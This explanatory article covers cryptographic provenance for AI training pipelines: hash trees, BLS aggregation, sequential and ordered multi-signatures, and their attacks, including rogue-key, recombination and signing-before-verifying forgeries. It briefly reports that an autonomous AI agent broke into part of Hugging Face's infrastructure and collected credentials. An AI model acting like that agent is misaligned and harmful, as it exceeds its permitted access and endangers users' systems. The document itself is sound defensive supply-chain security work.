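# Pairing-based aggregate signatures as tamper-evident provenance for AI training data and model weights

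## What is a chain of custody for training data and model weights, and what can a signature add to it?

A chain of custody is a record of who held or changed a thing, in what order, from its origin to its use. Police and courts rely on such records for physical evidence. The glossary entry *chain of CUSTODY*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes documenting each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the reason for the transfer. The entry *Chain Of Custody* in NIST's forensic lexicon also includes storage, up to the item's final return or disposal. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) tells organisations to check their logs routinely for gaps in transactions or access that could break the chain.

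Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to want the same kind of record for a model's training data and weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. An artefact here is a file or set of files whose history matters: a dataset, a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during or after training) or the weights a developer finally releases. Inspecting an artefact is a poor substitute for knowing its history. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can read a model's weights and predict what the model will do, and that tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

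Most developers cannot supply that history. According to *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026), people who ship language models can cite sources but cannot say exactly which data they trained on. This became a problem in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion image–text pairs on which developers had trained Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

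Deliberate tampering is the other worry. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares building a model to building software. The training data correspond roughly to a program's outside components, training to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. The paper identifies attacks, demonstrated or real, at most points in this process. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training process. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the main public hub for models and datasets, and anyone holding one could potentially upload a malicious model under someone else's name.

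### Five parties in a line

An imaginary pipeline with five parties illustrates the problem. The Collector gathers material from websites, archives and licensors into a raw dataset. The Curator removes duplicates and unwanted items and corrects labels to produce a curated dataset. The Trainer uses the curated dataset to train a base checkpoint. The Tuner trains the base checkpoint further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use and passes on the tuned weights. The Publisher converts the tuned weights into a format that other people can load and puts the release on a hub. Each party also writes and signs a stage statement, which records what it received, what it did and what it produced.

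Real pipelines are more complicated than a straight line of five. A developer can merge several checkpoints into one, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the result then has more than one parent. A method that fails on the simpler straight line is unlikely to do better on these pipelines.

In practice, outsiders must rely mostly on statements from the Trainer and the Tuner about their work, because they cannot check it by repeating it. Software can be checked that way if it has a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the same source code in the same environment and get the same file, bit for bit, so a mismatch reveals tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this fails for trained weights. Graphics processors schedule their work in varying order, and adding numbers in a different order changes how the sum is rounded. Over millions of training steps these small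 differences compound, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different weights. An outsider with the right inputs and code could still rerun the Curator's filter or the Publisher's format conversion and compare outputs, provided those steps are deterministic.

### What the record should expose

The paper *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for securing software supply chains and describes how an attacker or a careless insider can compromise a sequence of steps. If we apply its threats to the five parties and add one more, the later rewriting of a record, we get six events.

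- Someone alters a file between stages. The Curator hands over one dataset and the Trainer trains on another. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, recount how an attacker who buys an expired domain can change what later users download from it.
- Someone skips a stage. The Trainer takes the raw dataset directly and the filtering never happens. This need not be malicious, and Torres-Arias and colleagues count honest mistakes among the causes.
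- The stages run out of order. The Curator does remove the personal data, but only after the Trainer has taken a copy. Every party has done its job and the weights still reflect the unfiltered data.
- Someone else runs a stage. An unapproved contractor does the tuning, or the holder of a leaked token uploads a release in the Publisher's place.
- Someone rewrites the record afterwards. Faced with a copyright claim, the Trainer swaps its old statement for a new one that omits the disputed source.
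- Someone attaches a true record to the wrong weights. All five statements are genuine, but they belong to last year's model, or to a clean sibling of the model in the download.

Poisoned data that the Collector gathered in good faith is not on the list, since the custody of bad material can be impeccable.

### Digests, hash trees and signatures

The basic tool for detecting a changed file is the cryptographic hash function, which takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Gan and Ghodsi name the two properties that matter for security. Collision resistance means that it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and preimage resistance means that it is difficult to find an input that produces a given digest. Changing a single bit of a file gives, for all practical purposes, a different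 digest. If the Curator sends the Trainer the digest of the curated dataset by a reliable route, the Trainer can therefore check for changes by recomputing the digest from the files that arrived and comparing the two.

One digest for a whole dataset is a blunt instrument, though. It reveals that something changed but not where, and checking one item means hashing everything again. A hash tree (also known as a Merkle tree) solves this by hashing in layers. Write *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. For a dataset of four items with digests ℓ₁ to ℓ₄, the root of the tree is

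*r* = *H*( *H*(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂) ‖ *H*(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄) ).

The root commits to all four items. To prove that the third item belongs to the dataset, the Curator provides only ℓ₄ and *H*(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂). The verifier hashes the item, combines the result with these two values in the right order, and checks that the outcome equals *r*. The number of digests in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so a proof for a set of five billion items needs 33 digests, or about one kilobyte.

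*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a hash tree for a dataset of labelled sound recordings. Each leaf is the digest of a recording's identifier, its label and the digests of its files. If an attacker flips one label, the leaf changes, and so does every digest on the path up to and including the root. The trainer verifies the root before loading any data and aborts on a mismatch. Hash trees also make large amounts of data faster to hash, because a machine can hash the pieces in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi report that sequential hashing took up to 26 seconds for a model of 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

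A digest identifies a file but not its author, and someone who replaces the dataset on a server can usually replace the digest beside it too. A digital signature makes that replacement detectable. The signer generates two linked numbers, a secret key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. From the secret key and a message *m*, the signer computes a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns accept or reject. The usual security requirement is that an attacker without *sk* cannot, with any realistic amount of computing, produce a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its own choosing. For large artefacts, the signer signs a short message containing the digest or the root instead of processing terabytes with the secret key.

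A successful check therefore shows only that somebody with access to the secret key signed exactly this message. It does not show when they signed it or whether the message is true. Linking the key to the Curator, rather than to an impostor, requires another source of trust.

### Evidence of tampering, not protection from it

Signing a file makes it tamper-evident, which means that people can detect an unauthorised change afterwards. The signature doesn't stop anyone with write access from altering the file, so Chaudhuri and colleagues use the word loosely when they call signed provenance "tamper-proof". Meiklejohn and colleagues deliberately choose detection over prevention, on the grounds that preventing these attacks would mean solving old problems, such as malware and social engineering, that security researchers have never solved.

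Signatures and checksums reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe an attack in which hackers broke into a web server and sent people who wanted Linux Mint, a free operating system, to a modified disk image. The tampering was detectable, because every package in the image was signed and the image did not match the checksum on the site. The attackers still assembled a network of about a hundred hijacked machines within a couple of hours. An attacker may also delete a signature instead of forging one, which works wherever unsigned files are normal. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used its option for signing uploads, so a missing signature there would alarm nobody.

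Tampering by the signer is harder to detect. The Trainer holds the secret key, so if it wants to change its statement after a lawsuit, it can sign a new version that is as valid as the old one. Others can detect the substitution only if someone besides the Trainer kept the earlier version or something that depends on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends an append-only ledger of data changes so that no single party can manipulate the data without detection.

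### One signature at the end of the line

Suppose that only the Publisher signs, and that it signs the digest of the released weights. If users hold the Publisher's true public key and check the signature, they will detect any change to the weights after release, whether it comes from an intruder at the hub, a corrupted mirror or someone who has stolen an upload token but not the signing key. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and collected credentials there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Users of unsigned models had to rely on this report, but with a publisher's signature they could have checked the files directly.

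The Publisher's signature doesn't show whether the earlier steps were done correctly. If someone swapped the curated dataset on its way to the Trainer, the Publisher signs weights that came from the wrong data, and the signature verifies. It also verifies if nobody ran the Curator's filter, if the filtering came too late, or if a stranger did the tuning, because the digest depends only on the final files. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued jointly by cyber agencies from several countries, warns that hashes and signatures check data against its source but can't reveal what happened to it before publication. The developers of in-toto make the same point about software updates, where protecting the "last mile" may authenticate a product that was already compromised.

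The Publisher's signature covers the weights but not the stage statements, so anyone can edit those statements, or replace them with the true statements of another model, without invalidating the signature. If the Publisher signed the statements as well, users would have one party's word for the work of four others, and that party could revise the history and sign again at any time. A signature also doesn't stop a dishonest uploader. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones, including two that their own uploader had rewritten after release.

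The natural remedy is for all five parties to sign. The NSA guidance already asks whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision, and in the design in *Poisoned Acoustics*, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. But five separate signatures, each on its own party's output, may not form a chain. A valid Trainer's signature on a checkpoint does not necessarily show that the Curator had signed anything beforehand, or that the Trainer used what the Curator signed. For software, Torres-Arias and colleagues address this with a signed plan of who must do what and a signed statement for every step, which the user's machine checks against one another.

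Certain signature schemes, built on mathematical maps called pairings, may offer a more compact answer because they let several signers produce a single short signature that is valid only for a stated order of signers. Under the proposal, the Collector, Curator, Trainer, Tuner and Publisher would take turns adding to one such signature, over a record tied to the digests of what each received and produced. A user with the five public keys would then run one check, which should fail if someone had altered a file between stages, skipped or reordered a stage, run a stage in another party's place, rewritten the record, or attached it to the wrong weights.

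## How do pairings turn many signatures into one?

Five stage statements with ordinary signatures need five separate signature checks. An aggregate signature combines the five signatures into one short signature, even when they come from different signers and cover different messages. *Aggregate and Verifiably Encrypted Signatures from Bilinear Maps* (Boneh, Gentry and colleagues, 2003) introduced the idea and built its example from a pairing, a map that combines elements of two elliptic-curve groups into an element of a third group.

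### Pairings

A group here is a finite set of elements with a multiplication, in which every element is a power of one element, the generator *g*. Computing *g*^*x* from *g* and *x* is quick even when *x* is hundreds of bits long. Recovering *x* from *g*^*x* is the discrete logarithm problem, and for well-chosen groups nobody knows how to solve it on today's computers. A signer can therefore publish *g*^*x* as a public key and keep *x* secret.

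Take three such groups, G₁, G₂ and G₃, each with the same prime number *p* of elements, and let *g*₁ and *g*₂ generate the first two. A pairing is an efficiently computable map *e* that takes one element of G₁ and one of G₂ to an element of G₃ and satisfies

*e*(*u*^*a*, *v*^*b*) = *e*(*u*, *v*)^(*ab*)

for all *u*, *v*, *a* and *b*. It must also satisfy *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂) ≠ 1, which rules out the useless map that sends everything to 1. Two consequences matter below. An exponent can move across the comma, so *e*(*u*^*a*, *v*) = *e*(*u*, *v*^*a*). And a product inside the pairing becomes a product outside it: *e*(*u*₁*u*₂, *v*) = *e*(*u*₁, *v*) · *e*(*u*₂, *v*).

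With a pairing, anyone can test whether two public elements have the same secret exponent without learning the exponent. But computing *u*^*a* from *u*, *v* and *v*^*a* remains hard, and the pairing gives no known way to do it. This is the computational co-Diffie–Hellman problem (co-CDH, or plain CDH when the two groups are the same). Signatures need this combination of easy checking and hard computing.

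### The BLS signature

The Boneh–Lynn–Shacham signature, BLS for short, uses little more than the first of those consequences. The signer picks a random secret key *x* and publishes *pk* = *g*₂^*x*. The hash function *H* here turns a message of any length into an element of G₁ instead of a string of bits. To sign *m*, the signer computes

σ = *H*(*m*)^*x*,

and the whole signature is this one group element. The verifier accepts if

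*e*(σ, *g*₂) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *pk*).

For an honest signature, both sides equal *e*(*H*(*m*), *g*₂)^*x*.

A toy version with groups of 11 elements, where exponents wrap around at 11, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the Curator's secret key is 3 and its statement hashes to *g*₁^5. The Curator's signature is *g*₁^15, which equals *g*₁^4. The left side of the check is then *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂)^4. The right side is *e*(*g*₁^5, *g*₂^3), or *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂)^15, which also equals *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂)^4. In a real group, the exponents are too large for anyone to recover.

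An attacker who wants to forge the Curator's signature has to compute *H*(*m*)^*x* from *H*(*m*), *g*₂ and *g*₂^*x*, which is the co-CDH problem. The proof that forging is as hard as solving co-CDH treats *H* as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. No real hash function behaves this way, so the proof is strong evidence but not quite a guarantee. Boneh and colleagues put the signatures at half the length of those from DSA, an older standard, at similar security.

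### Multiplying the signatures

To aggregate *n* BLS signatures, multiply them:

σ = σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₙ.

The result is still a single element of G₁. The verifier takes it together with all the messages and public keys and checks that

*e*(σ, *g*₂) = *e*(*H*(*m*₁), *pk*₁) · *e*(*H*(*m*₂), *pk*₂) · … · *e*(*H*(*m*ₙ), *pk*ₙ).

In the toy example, suppose the Trainer's key is 7 and its statement hashes to *g*₁^2. Its signature is then *g*₁^14, which wraps around to *g*₁^3. Multiplying this by the Curator's signature, *g*₁^4, gives *g*₁^7. On the right side, the exponents 15 and 14 add up to 29, which also wraps around to 7.

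Checking the aggregate signature takes *n* + 1 pairings for *n* signers, so six for the five parties. The work of verification therefore grows with the number of signers, but the signature stays the same size. Multiplying the signatures together requires no secret key, so even an outsider whom the signers distrust can do it after they have signed, all at once or a few signatures at a time.

The security definition lets the attacker choose every public key except one and obtain the honest signer's signature on any messages it likes. The attacker wins if it then produces a valid aggregate in which the honest signer appears to have signed a message it never signed. So even if the other four parties conspire, they cannot attribute an invented statement to the Curator. The proof requires all the messages in an aggregate to be different, because otherwise an attacker could derive its own public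 key from somebody else's and sign for both (a rogue-key attack). The messages will differ if each signer puts its own public key in front of its message before hashing.

Multiplication commutes, which is a problem for a chain of custody. σ₁ · σ₂ and σ₂ · σ₁ are the same element, and the product on the right side of the check does not depend on the order of its factors either. The same aggregate therefore passes whether a user lists the Curator or the Trainer first.

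*History-Free Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Schröder, 2012) lists further ways to rearrange these aggregates. If the Curator has also published its signature separately, anyone can divide it out of the five-party aggregate and obtain a valid one for the other four. Without the separate signature, extracting it is as hard as the CDH problem. A user who insists on seeing all five keys would notice the gap. Recombining aggregates is harder to notice because the list of keys stays complete. Suppose the Curator has signed two versions of a dataset, D₁ and D₂, and the Trainer two checkpoints, W₁ and W₂. Someone who holds the aggregates for (D₂, W₁) and (D₁, W₂) can multiply them and divide by the aggregate for (D₁, W₁). The result is a valid aggregate for (D₂, W₂), a combination that nobody had put together. None of this counts as forgery under the 2003 definition, since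 each party did sign its own message, but a user checking provenance wants to know about the combination.

### Taking turns

Lee, Lee and Yung sort aggregate schemes into three families in *Sequential Aggregate Signatures with Short Public Keys*. In full aggregation, as in the 2003 scheme, anyone can combine signatures freely. Synchronized aggregation combines only signatures that share a value, such as a time period. In sequential aggregation, each signer in turn adds its signature to the aggregate it received from the previous signer, which seems well suited to a pipeline.

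Sequential aggregation did not begin with pairings. Lysyanskaya, Micali and colleagues (2004), in *Sequential Aggregate Signatures from Trapdoor Permutations*, built it from functions that anyone can compute forwards but only the holder of a secret can reverse. RSA, the older public-key system, supplies such a function: anyone can raise a number to the public power *e* modulo *N* (this *e* is a number, not the pairing), and only the key's owner knows the power *d* that undoes it. Signer number *i* receives the aggregate so far, σ′, and computes

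*h* = *H*(all messages up to *i*, all public keys up to *i*) and σ = (*h* + σ′)^*d* mod *N*.

The verifier works backwards from the last signer. It raises σ to that signer's exponent *e* and subtracts *h* to get the previous signer's aggregate, then repeats this for each earlier signer. After the first signer's step, zero should remain. This uses no pairings, only one RSA operation per signer.

This construction records the order of signing. The layers can be removed only in the reverse of the order in which signers added them, and each *h* depends on the whole list of earlier messages and keys. Under the security definition, an attacker wins if it shows the honest signer's signature on top of a list of predecessors that the signer never endorsed, even if the signer's own message is genuine. With RSA keys, a malicious signer can choose a modulus for which the function has no unique inverse,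 so the scheme makes *e* a prime larger than *N*, which slows verification. The signers' moduli also differ, so either the signers must sign in order of increasing modulus or the signature grows by one bit per signer.

In 2006, Lu, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced pairings to sequential aggregation in *Sequential Aggregate Signatures and Multisignatures Without Random Oracles*, to remove the idealised hash function from the proof. Their aggregate has two elements, the product of the signers' contributions and *g*^*r*, a random value that all the contributions share. Each signer computes its signature using the randomness already in the aggregate, multiplies it into the product, and then changes the randomness. Without this last step, whoever made the previous aggregate could compute the signer's private key.

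In this scheme the signers sign in sequence, but the verifier again checks a product over all signers. Lu and colleagues state that verification has no inherent order, which they present as a convenience because the verifier need not know who signed first. The check takes two pairings however many signers there are. The drawback is that the public keys are large. Lee and colleagues count about 160 group elements per key, at a security level that was modest even then. Lee and colleagues' own scheme needs only 11 per key, but its signatures have eight elements and verification takes eight pairings.

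### The 2020 scheme, step by step

Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran published a more compact scheme in 2020, with one group element per public key and three per signature. *Ordered Multi-Signatures with Public-Key Aggregation from SXDH Assumption* (Tezuka and Tanaka, 2025) restates the scheme in full and extends it. The description below follows that paper's version, with simpler notation.

Setup happens once for everybody. Someone picks secret numbers *d*, *s* and *t*, a generator *g*₁ of G₁ and an element *P* of G₂, and publishes *g*₁ and *P* together with

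*X* = *g*₁^*s*, *Y* = *g*₁^*t*, *Q* = *P*^*d* and *U* = *P*^(*t* − *ds*).

Whoever does this must then erase *s* and *t*. An attacker who has both numbers and one signature that the Trainer made as the first signer can remove *s* and *t* from that signature and then sign anything in the Trainer's name.

Each signer picks two secret numbers, *y* and *z*, and publishes the single element *V* = *P*^*z* / *Q*^*y*, which equals *P*^(*z* − *dy*).

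The signature is a triple (*A*, *B*, *C*) of elements of G₁, and the first signer starts from (*g*₁, *X*, *Y*). A message *m* is a nonzero number modulo *p*, which a signer can derive from the digest of its statement. To add its signature, the signer chooses a fresh random number *r* and replaces

- *A* by *A*^*r*,
- *B* by (*B* · *A*^(*my*))^*r*,
- *C* by (*C* · *A*^(*mz*))^*r*.

After *n* honest signers, *B* equals *A* to the power *s* + *m*₁*y*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ, and *C* equals *A* to the power *t* + *m*₁*z*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*z*ₙ. The verifier knows none of these exponents but can check that

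*e*(*A*, *U* · *V*₁^*m*₁ · … · *V*ₙ^*m*ₙ) · *e*(*B*, *Q*) = *e*(*C*, *P*).

This can be shown by writing each pairing as a power of *e*(*A*, *P*). The first factor has the exponent *t* − *ds* plus the sum of all *m*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *dy*ᵢ), and the second has *d* times the exponent of *B*. When these exponents are added, every term containing *d* cancels, leaving the exponent of *C*. The check uses three pairings regardless of the number of signers in the chain.

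Messages must not be zero, because *V*^0 = 1 would let anyone list a party that had never signed. No key may appear twice either, which is inconvenient when one company both trains and tunes a model. The company could use a separate key for each role. Lu and colleagues, whose scheme has the same rule, suggest instead that the signer divide its earlier signature out of the aggregate and sign both messages together.

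Swapping the Curator and the Trainer in the list doesn't change the result of the check, because the keys and messages enter it only through the product *V*₁^*m*₁ · … · *V*ₙ^*m*ₙ, which is the same in any order. As long as each message stays with its key, all *n*! orders of the list (120 for the five parties) pass or all of them fail. Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier could not recover the true order from the signature. Every signer raises all three elements to a random power, so *A* ends up as a random element, and *B* and *C* follow from *A* and the sums in the exponents. Honest signers working in two different orders would therefore produce signatures with exactly the same distribution.

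"Sequential" describes how the signers make the signature, but doesn't by itself mean that anyone can check the order afterwards. The name was less misleading in 2012, when Fischlin and colleagues wrote that every known sequential scheme except the one from 2006 showed the order. If the Trainer copies the data before the Curator filters it and both then sign using the 2020 scheme, the user can't tell from the signature that they signed in the wrong order.

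### Signing before checking

The 2004, 2006 and 2020 schemes require each signer to verify the aggregate so far before adding to it. The security of the signer's own key can depend on this check. Brogle, Goldberg and Reyzin warn in *Sequential Aggregate Signatures with Lazy Verification from Trapdoor Permutations* that an attacker can send one malformed aggregate to a signer who skips this check and turn the reply into a valid signature on a message the signer never meant to sign.

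In the RSA scheme, an attacker needs only one subtraction to get the Trainer's signature on a damaging statement. Suppose the Trainer is about to sign a harmless statement with hash value *h*, and the damaging statement has hash value *h*\*. The attacker passes on σ′ = *h*\* − *h* as the supposed aggregate so far. The Trainer then computes (*h* + σ′)^*d* = (*h*\*)^*d*, which is its signature on the damaging statement.

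The 2020 scheme has the same weakness if a signer skips the check. Let *m* be the number the Trainer is about to sign, *m*\* the one the attacker wants signed, and *k* = *m*/*m*\*. The attacker submits (*g*₁, *X*^*k*, *Y*^*k*). The Trainer returns a triple in which *B* is *A* to the power *ks* + *my*, and the attacker raises *B* to the power 1/*k*. The exponent becomes *s* + *m*\**y*, as in an honest signature on *m*\*, and the same step works on *C*. In both cases the bogus aggregate would have failed verification, so a Trainer that checked first would have refused to sign.

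Even if the signer checks the aggregate it receives, the original proof for the 2020 scheme has a gap. The verification equation constrains *B* and *C* only jointly, so it still holds if *B* is multiplied by some element *F* and *C* by *F*^*d*, although neither element then has its honest form. Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran's proof has to imitate the honest signer's replies to an attacker, and they wrote that it is easy to see that the imitations look right. Tezuka and Tanaka point out that this is true only if the aggregate the attacker submits has its honest form. They then show that an attacker could find a suitable *F* and *F*^*d* only by solving the double pairing problem, which cryptographers also believe to be hard, so a malformed aggregate almost never passes the check.

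With that repair, the scheme is secure under the symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH) assumption, with no random oracle. This assumption is that, in both G₁ and G₂, nobody who sees *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* can distinguish *g*^(*ab*) from a random element. The proof also assumes that every signer registered its public key with proof that it knows the secret key (the certified-key model). The repair didn't change the scheme, but the gap remained in a published proof for five years, which is a reason for caution with schemes that few people have examined.

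Some signers don't have time to check what they receive before signing. The standard example is BGPsec, a protocol in which the networks that make up the internet sign the routes they announce to each other. According to Brogle and colleagues, a router in 2012 might need the public keys of some 41,000 networks, and it could receive more than 300,000 routes at once after a broken connection. The protocol therefore allows lazy verification, in which a router signs immediately and checks when it has time. It also specifies that routers should sign even some announcements that have failed the check.

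Brogle and colleagues make this safe for RSA-type signatures by having each signer mix a fresh random string into its hash. A signer doesn't need its predecessors' keys or messages. The strings become part of the combined signature, so it grows a little with each signer. It is still shorter than separate RSA signatures when there are two or more signers, and shorter than separate signatures from ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve standard, when there are seven or more. However, each signer vouches only for its own message.

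Fischlin and colleagues reach a similar goal with BLS signatures. In their history-free scheme, a signer computes a chain value

*c* = *h*(*e*(σ′, *g*₂), *m*, *pk*′, *c*′)

from the aggregate so far, its own message, and the previous signer's public key and chain value, where *h* is an ordinary hash function. It signs *c* instead of *m* and multiplies the result into the aggregate. Before doing so it checks only its immediate predecessor's signature, which travels alongside. The final verifier recomputes all the chain values from the first onwards and then runs the 2003 check on them. Because each value depends on the one before, exchanging two signers changes the values and the check fails. So the order of a plain product becomes visible once the signed messages are linked. If a signer does have the earlier keys and messages, it can also put a hash of the full list in front of its own message.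 That gives the protection of the 2004 definition as well, still without verifying all the earlier signatures.

A training pipeline has little need for lazy verification because it has only a few signers, and days or months pass between signatures. A Trainer about to spend heavily on a run also has good reason to check the Curator's signature first. But an automated signing service that adds its signature to any aggregate it receives, without verifying it first, would be open to the attacks above.

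### The schemes compared

Schemes trade off reliance on random oracles, signature length and the number of pairings. Pointcheval and Sanders's 2016 sequential scheme, which Tezuka and Tanaka include in their comparison, uses only two elements and two pairings. But it depends on an interactive assumption, which says that an attacker cannot solve a problem even when it can query someone who knows the secret. Such an assumption is harder to test than a fixed mathematical problem. The 2020 scheme uses one more element and one more pairing but depends only on SXDH.

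In the table, *n* is the number of signers and "elements" are group elements.

| Scheme | Assumption | Signature size | Pairings per verification | Does the check depend on order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, 2003 | co-CDH, random oracle | 1 element | *n* + 1 | No |
| Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2004 | Trapdoor permutation such as RSA, random oracle | 1 RSA value, plus up to *n* bits | None (*n* RSA operations) | Yes |
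| Lu and colleagues, 2006 | CDH | 2 elements | 2 | No |
| Brogle and colleagues, 2012 | Trapdoor permutation such as RSA, random oracle | 1 RSA value and a hash value, plus a short string per signer | None (*n* RSA operations) | Yes |
| Fischlin and colleagues, 2012 | Security of BLS, collision-resistant hash | 2 elements, a digest and a public key | *n* + 1 | Yes |
| Pointcheval and Sanders, 2016 | Interactive | 2 elements | 2 | No |
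| Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran, 2020 | SXDH | 3 elements | 3 | No |

Tezuka and Tanaka count three pairings for the 2006 scheme, while its inventors count two, which matches the verification equation. *Pairing-Based Aggregate Signatures without Random Oracles* (Hohenberger, Waters and Wu, 2025) continues the work on free aggregation with a scheme that lets anyone combine signatures into two group elements without an idealised hash function. However, the maximum number of signers must be fixed in advance, and each individual signature grows with that maximum.

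The savings are smaller than the signature sizes suggest. As Brogle and colleagues note, signatures are rarely sent without their messages, and when the messages differ, their total length grows with every signer. A user who checks the five parties' chain still needs all five stage statements and all five public keys, and for so few signers the difference between three pairings and six is slight. The stronger reason to consider these schemes for provenance would be a check that fails when the signing order is wrong, and unordered schemes can be adapted to provide it. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) shows how to convert a sequential aggregate scheme into an ordered multi-signature, in which all parties sign the same message and each also signs its position in the signing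 order.

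## How does an ordered multi-signature record who signed first?

Boldyreva and colleagues introduced ordered multi-signatures for internet routers. These signatures verify only against a list of the signers' public keys in the correct order. A data packet crosses many networks, whose operators may want to know that it took an approved path. If a router in each network signs the packet before forwarding it, the next network can refuse packets that came another way, and the sender can later check the whole route. These checks work only if the signature fixes the order of the routers as well as their identities.

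Router operators can have a reason to lie about the order. Orchid, another use that the 2007 paper considers, is a system that finds where packets get lost or arrive out of sequence. Routers leave marks in passing packets, and certain patterns of marks point to a fault at the router immediately upstream. An operator could frame a competitor by making the competitor's router appear directly upstream of its own. Orchid sends a probe to find out which routers are on the path, and the paper proposes that they sign this probe in order.

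Earlier multi-signatures with a verifiable order required the signers to exchange several rounds of messages, which is impractical for routers. Each router could instead hold a separate key pair for every position in which it might sign, but Boldyreva and colleagues reject this because the keys would take up too much space. Storage is less of a problem for a training pipeline, where the Curator would normally sign second and could use a single key pair.

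### The 2007 construction

The scheme uses a symmetric pairing, in which both inputs come from the same group G with generator *g*. A hash function *H* turns messages into elements of G. Each signer picks three secret numbers *s*, *t* and *u*, and publishes

*S* = *g*^*s*, *T* = *g*^*t* and *U* = *g*^*u*.

The signature is a pair of group elements (*Q*, *R*), and the first signer starts from (1, 1). The signer in place *i* receives the message *m*, the signature so far and the list of the *i* − 1 earlier public keys. It verifies that signature and refuses to continue if the check fails. It then picks a fresh random number *r* and computes

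- *R*′ = *R* · *g*^*r*,
- *X* = (*R*′)^(*t* + *iu*),
- *Y* = (*T*₁*U*₁^1 · *T*₂*U*₂^2 · … · *T*ᵢ₋₁*U*ᵢ₋₁^(*i*−1))^*r*,
- *Q*′ = *H*(*m*)^*s* · *Q* · *X* · *Y*,

and passes on (*Q*′, *R*′). The first signer has no predecessors, so its *Y* is 1.

To verify a signature by *n* signers, the user checks that no key appears twice in the list and that

*e*(*Q*, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *S*₁ · … · *S*ₙ) · *e*(*T*₁*U*₁^1 · *T*₂*U*₂^2 · … · *T*ₙ*U*ₙ^*n*, *R*).

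The exponents show why this works. Write *w*ᵢ for *t*ᵢ + *iu*ᵢ and ρ for the sum of all the signers' random numbers, so that *R* = *g*^ρ. After *n* honest signers,

*Q* = *H*(*m*)^(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) · *g*^(ρ(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)).

The factor with *H*(*m*) is a product of BLS signatures on one message, which is the same in any order. The other factor depends on the order because the secret *u* of the signer in place *i* is multiplied by *i*. The verifier likewise raises *U*ᵢ to the power *i*, which ties each key to its place in the list.

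*X* and *Y* keep this second factor in the right form. When signer *i* raises the total randomness from ρ to ρ + *r*, the exponent has to grow from ρ(*w*₁ + … + *w*ᵢ₋₁) to (ρ + *r*)(*w*₁ + … + *w*ᵢ). *Y* adds *r*(*w*₁ + … + *w*ᵢ₋₁) to the exponent, and *X* adds the remaining (ρ + *r*)*w*ᵢ. The signer can compute *Y* from the earlier signers' public keys because it chose *r*, and it can compute *X* because it knows its own *t* and *u*.

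To move the Curator from place two to place three, an attacker must, among other changes, multiply *Q* by *g*^(ρ*u*), where *u* is the Curator's secret. The attacker can see *R* = *g*^ρ and *U* = *g*^*u*, but computing *g*^(ρ*u*) from them is the CDH problem.

The signature records which place number each signer used, not when they signed. The finished signature has the same distribution whatever order the contributions were combined in. A check before signing connects the place numbers to the actual sequence. An honest Trainer signs in place three only if it has received a valid signature by two others.

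### A toy example

Take a group of 101 elements, so that exponents wrap around at 101, and let the Curator sign first and the Trainer second. The message hashes to *g*^10. The two signers' secrets are:

| | *s* | *t* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Trainer | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The Curator picks the random number 2, so *R* = *g*^2. The Curator's exponent for place one is 2 + 1·5 = 7. The exponent of *Q* is therefore 10·3 + 2·7 = 44.

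The Trainer checks this and picks the random number 4, which brings the total randomness to 6 and makes *R* = *g*^6. The Trainer's exponent for place two is 4 + 2·9 = 22. The Trainer starts with the 44 it received and adds 10·7 = 70 for its signature on the message, 6·22 = 132 for *X* and 4·7 = 28 for *Y*. The sum is 274, which wraps around to 72, so *Q* = *g*^72.

A user who lists the Curator first and the Trainer second computes the right-hand side of the check from the public keys. The first pairing contributes 10·(3 + 7) = 100 and the second contributes (7 + 22)·6 = 174. Their sum is 274, which again reduces to 72, so the signature passes.

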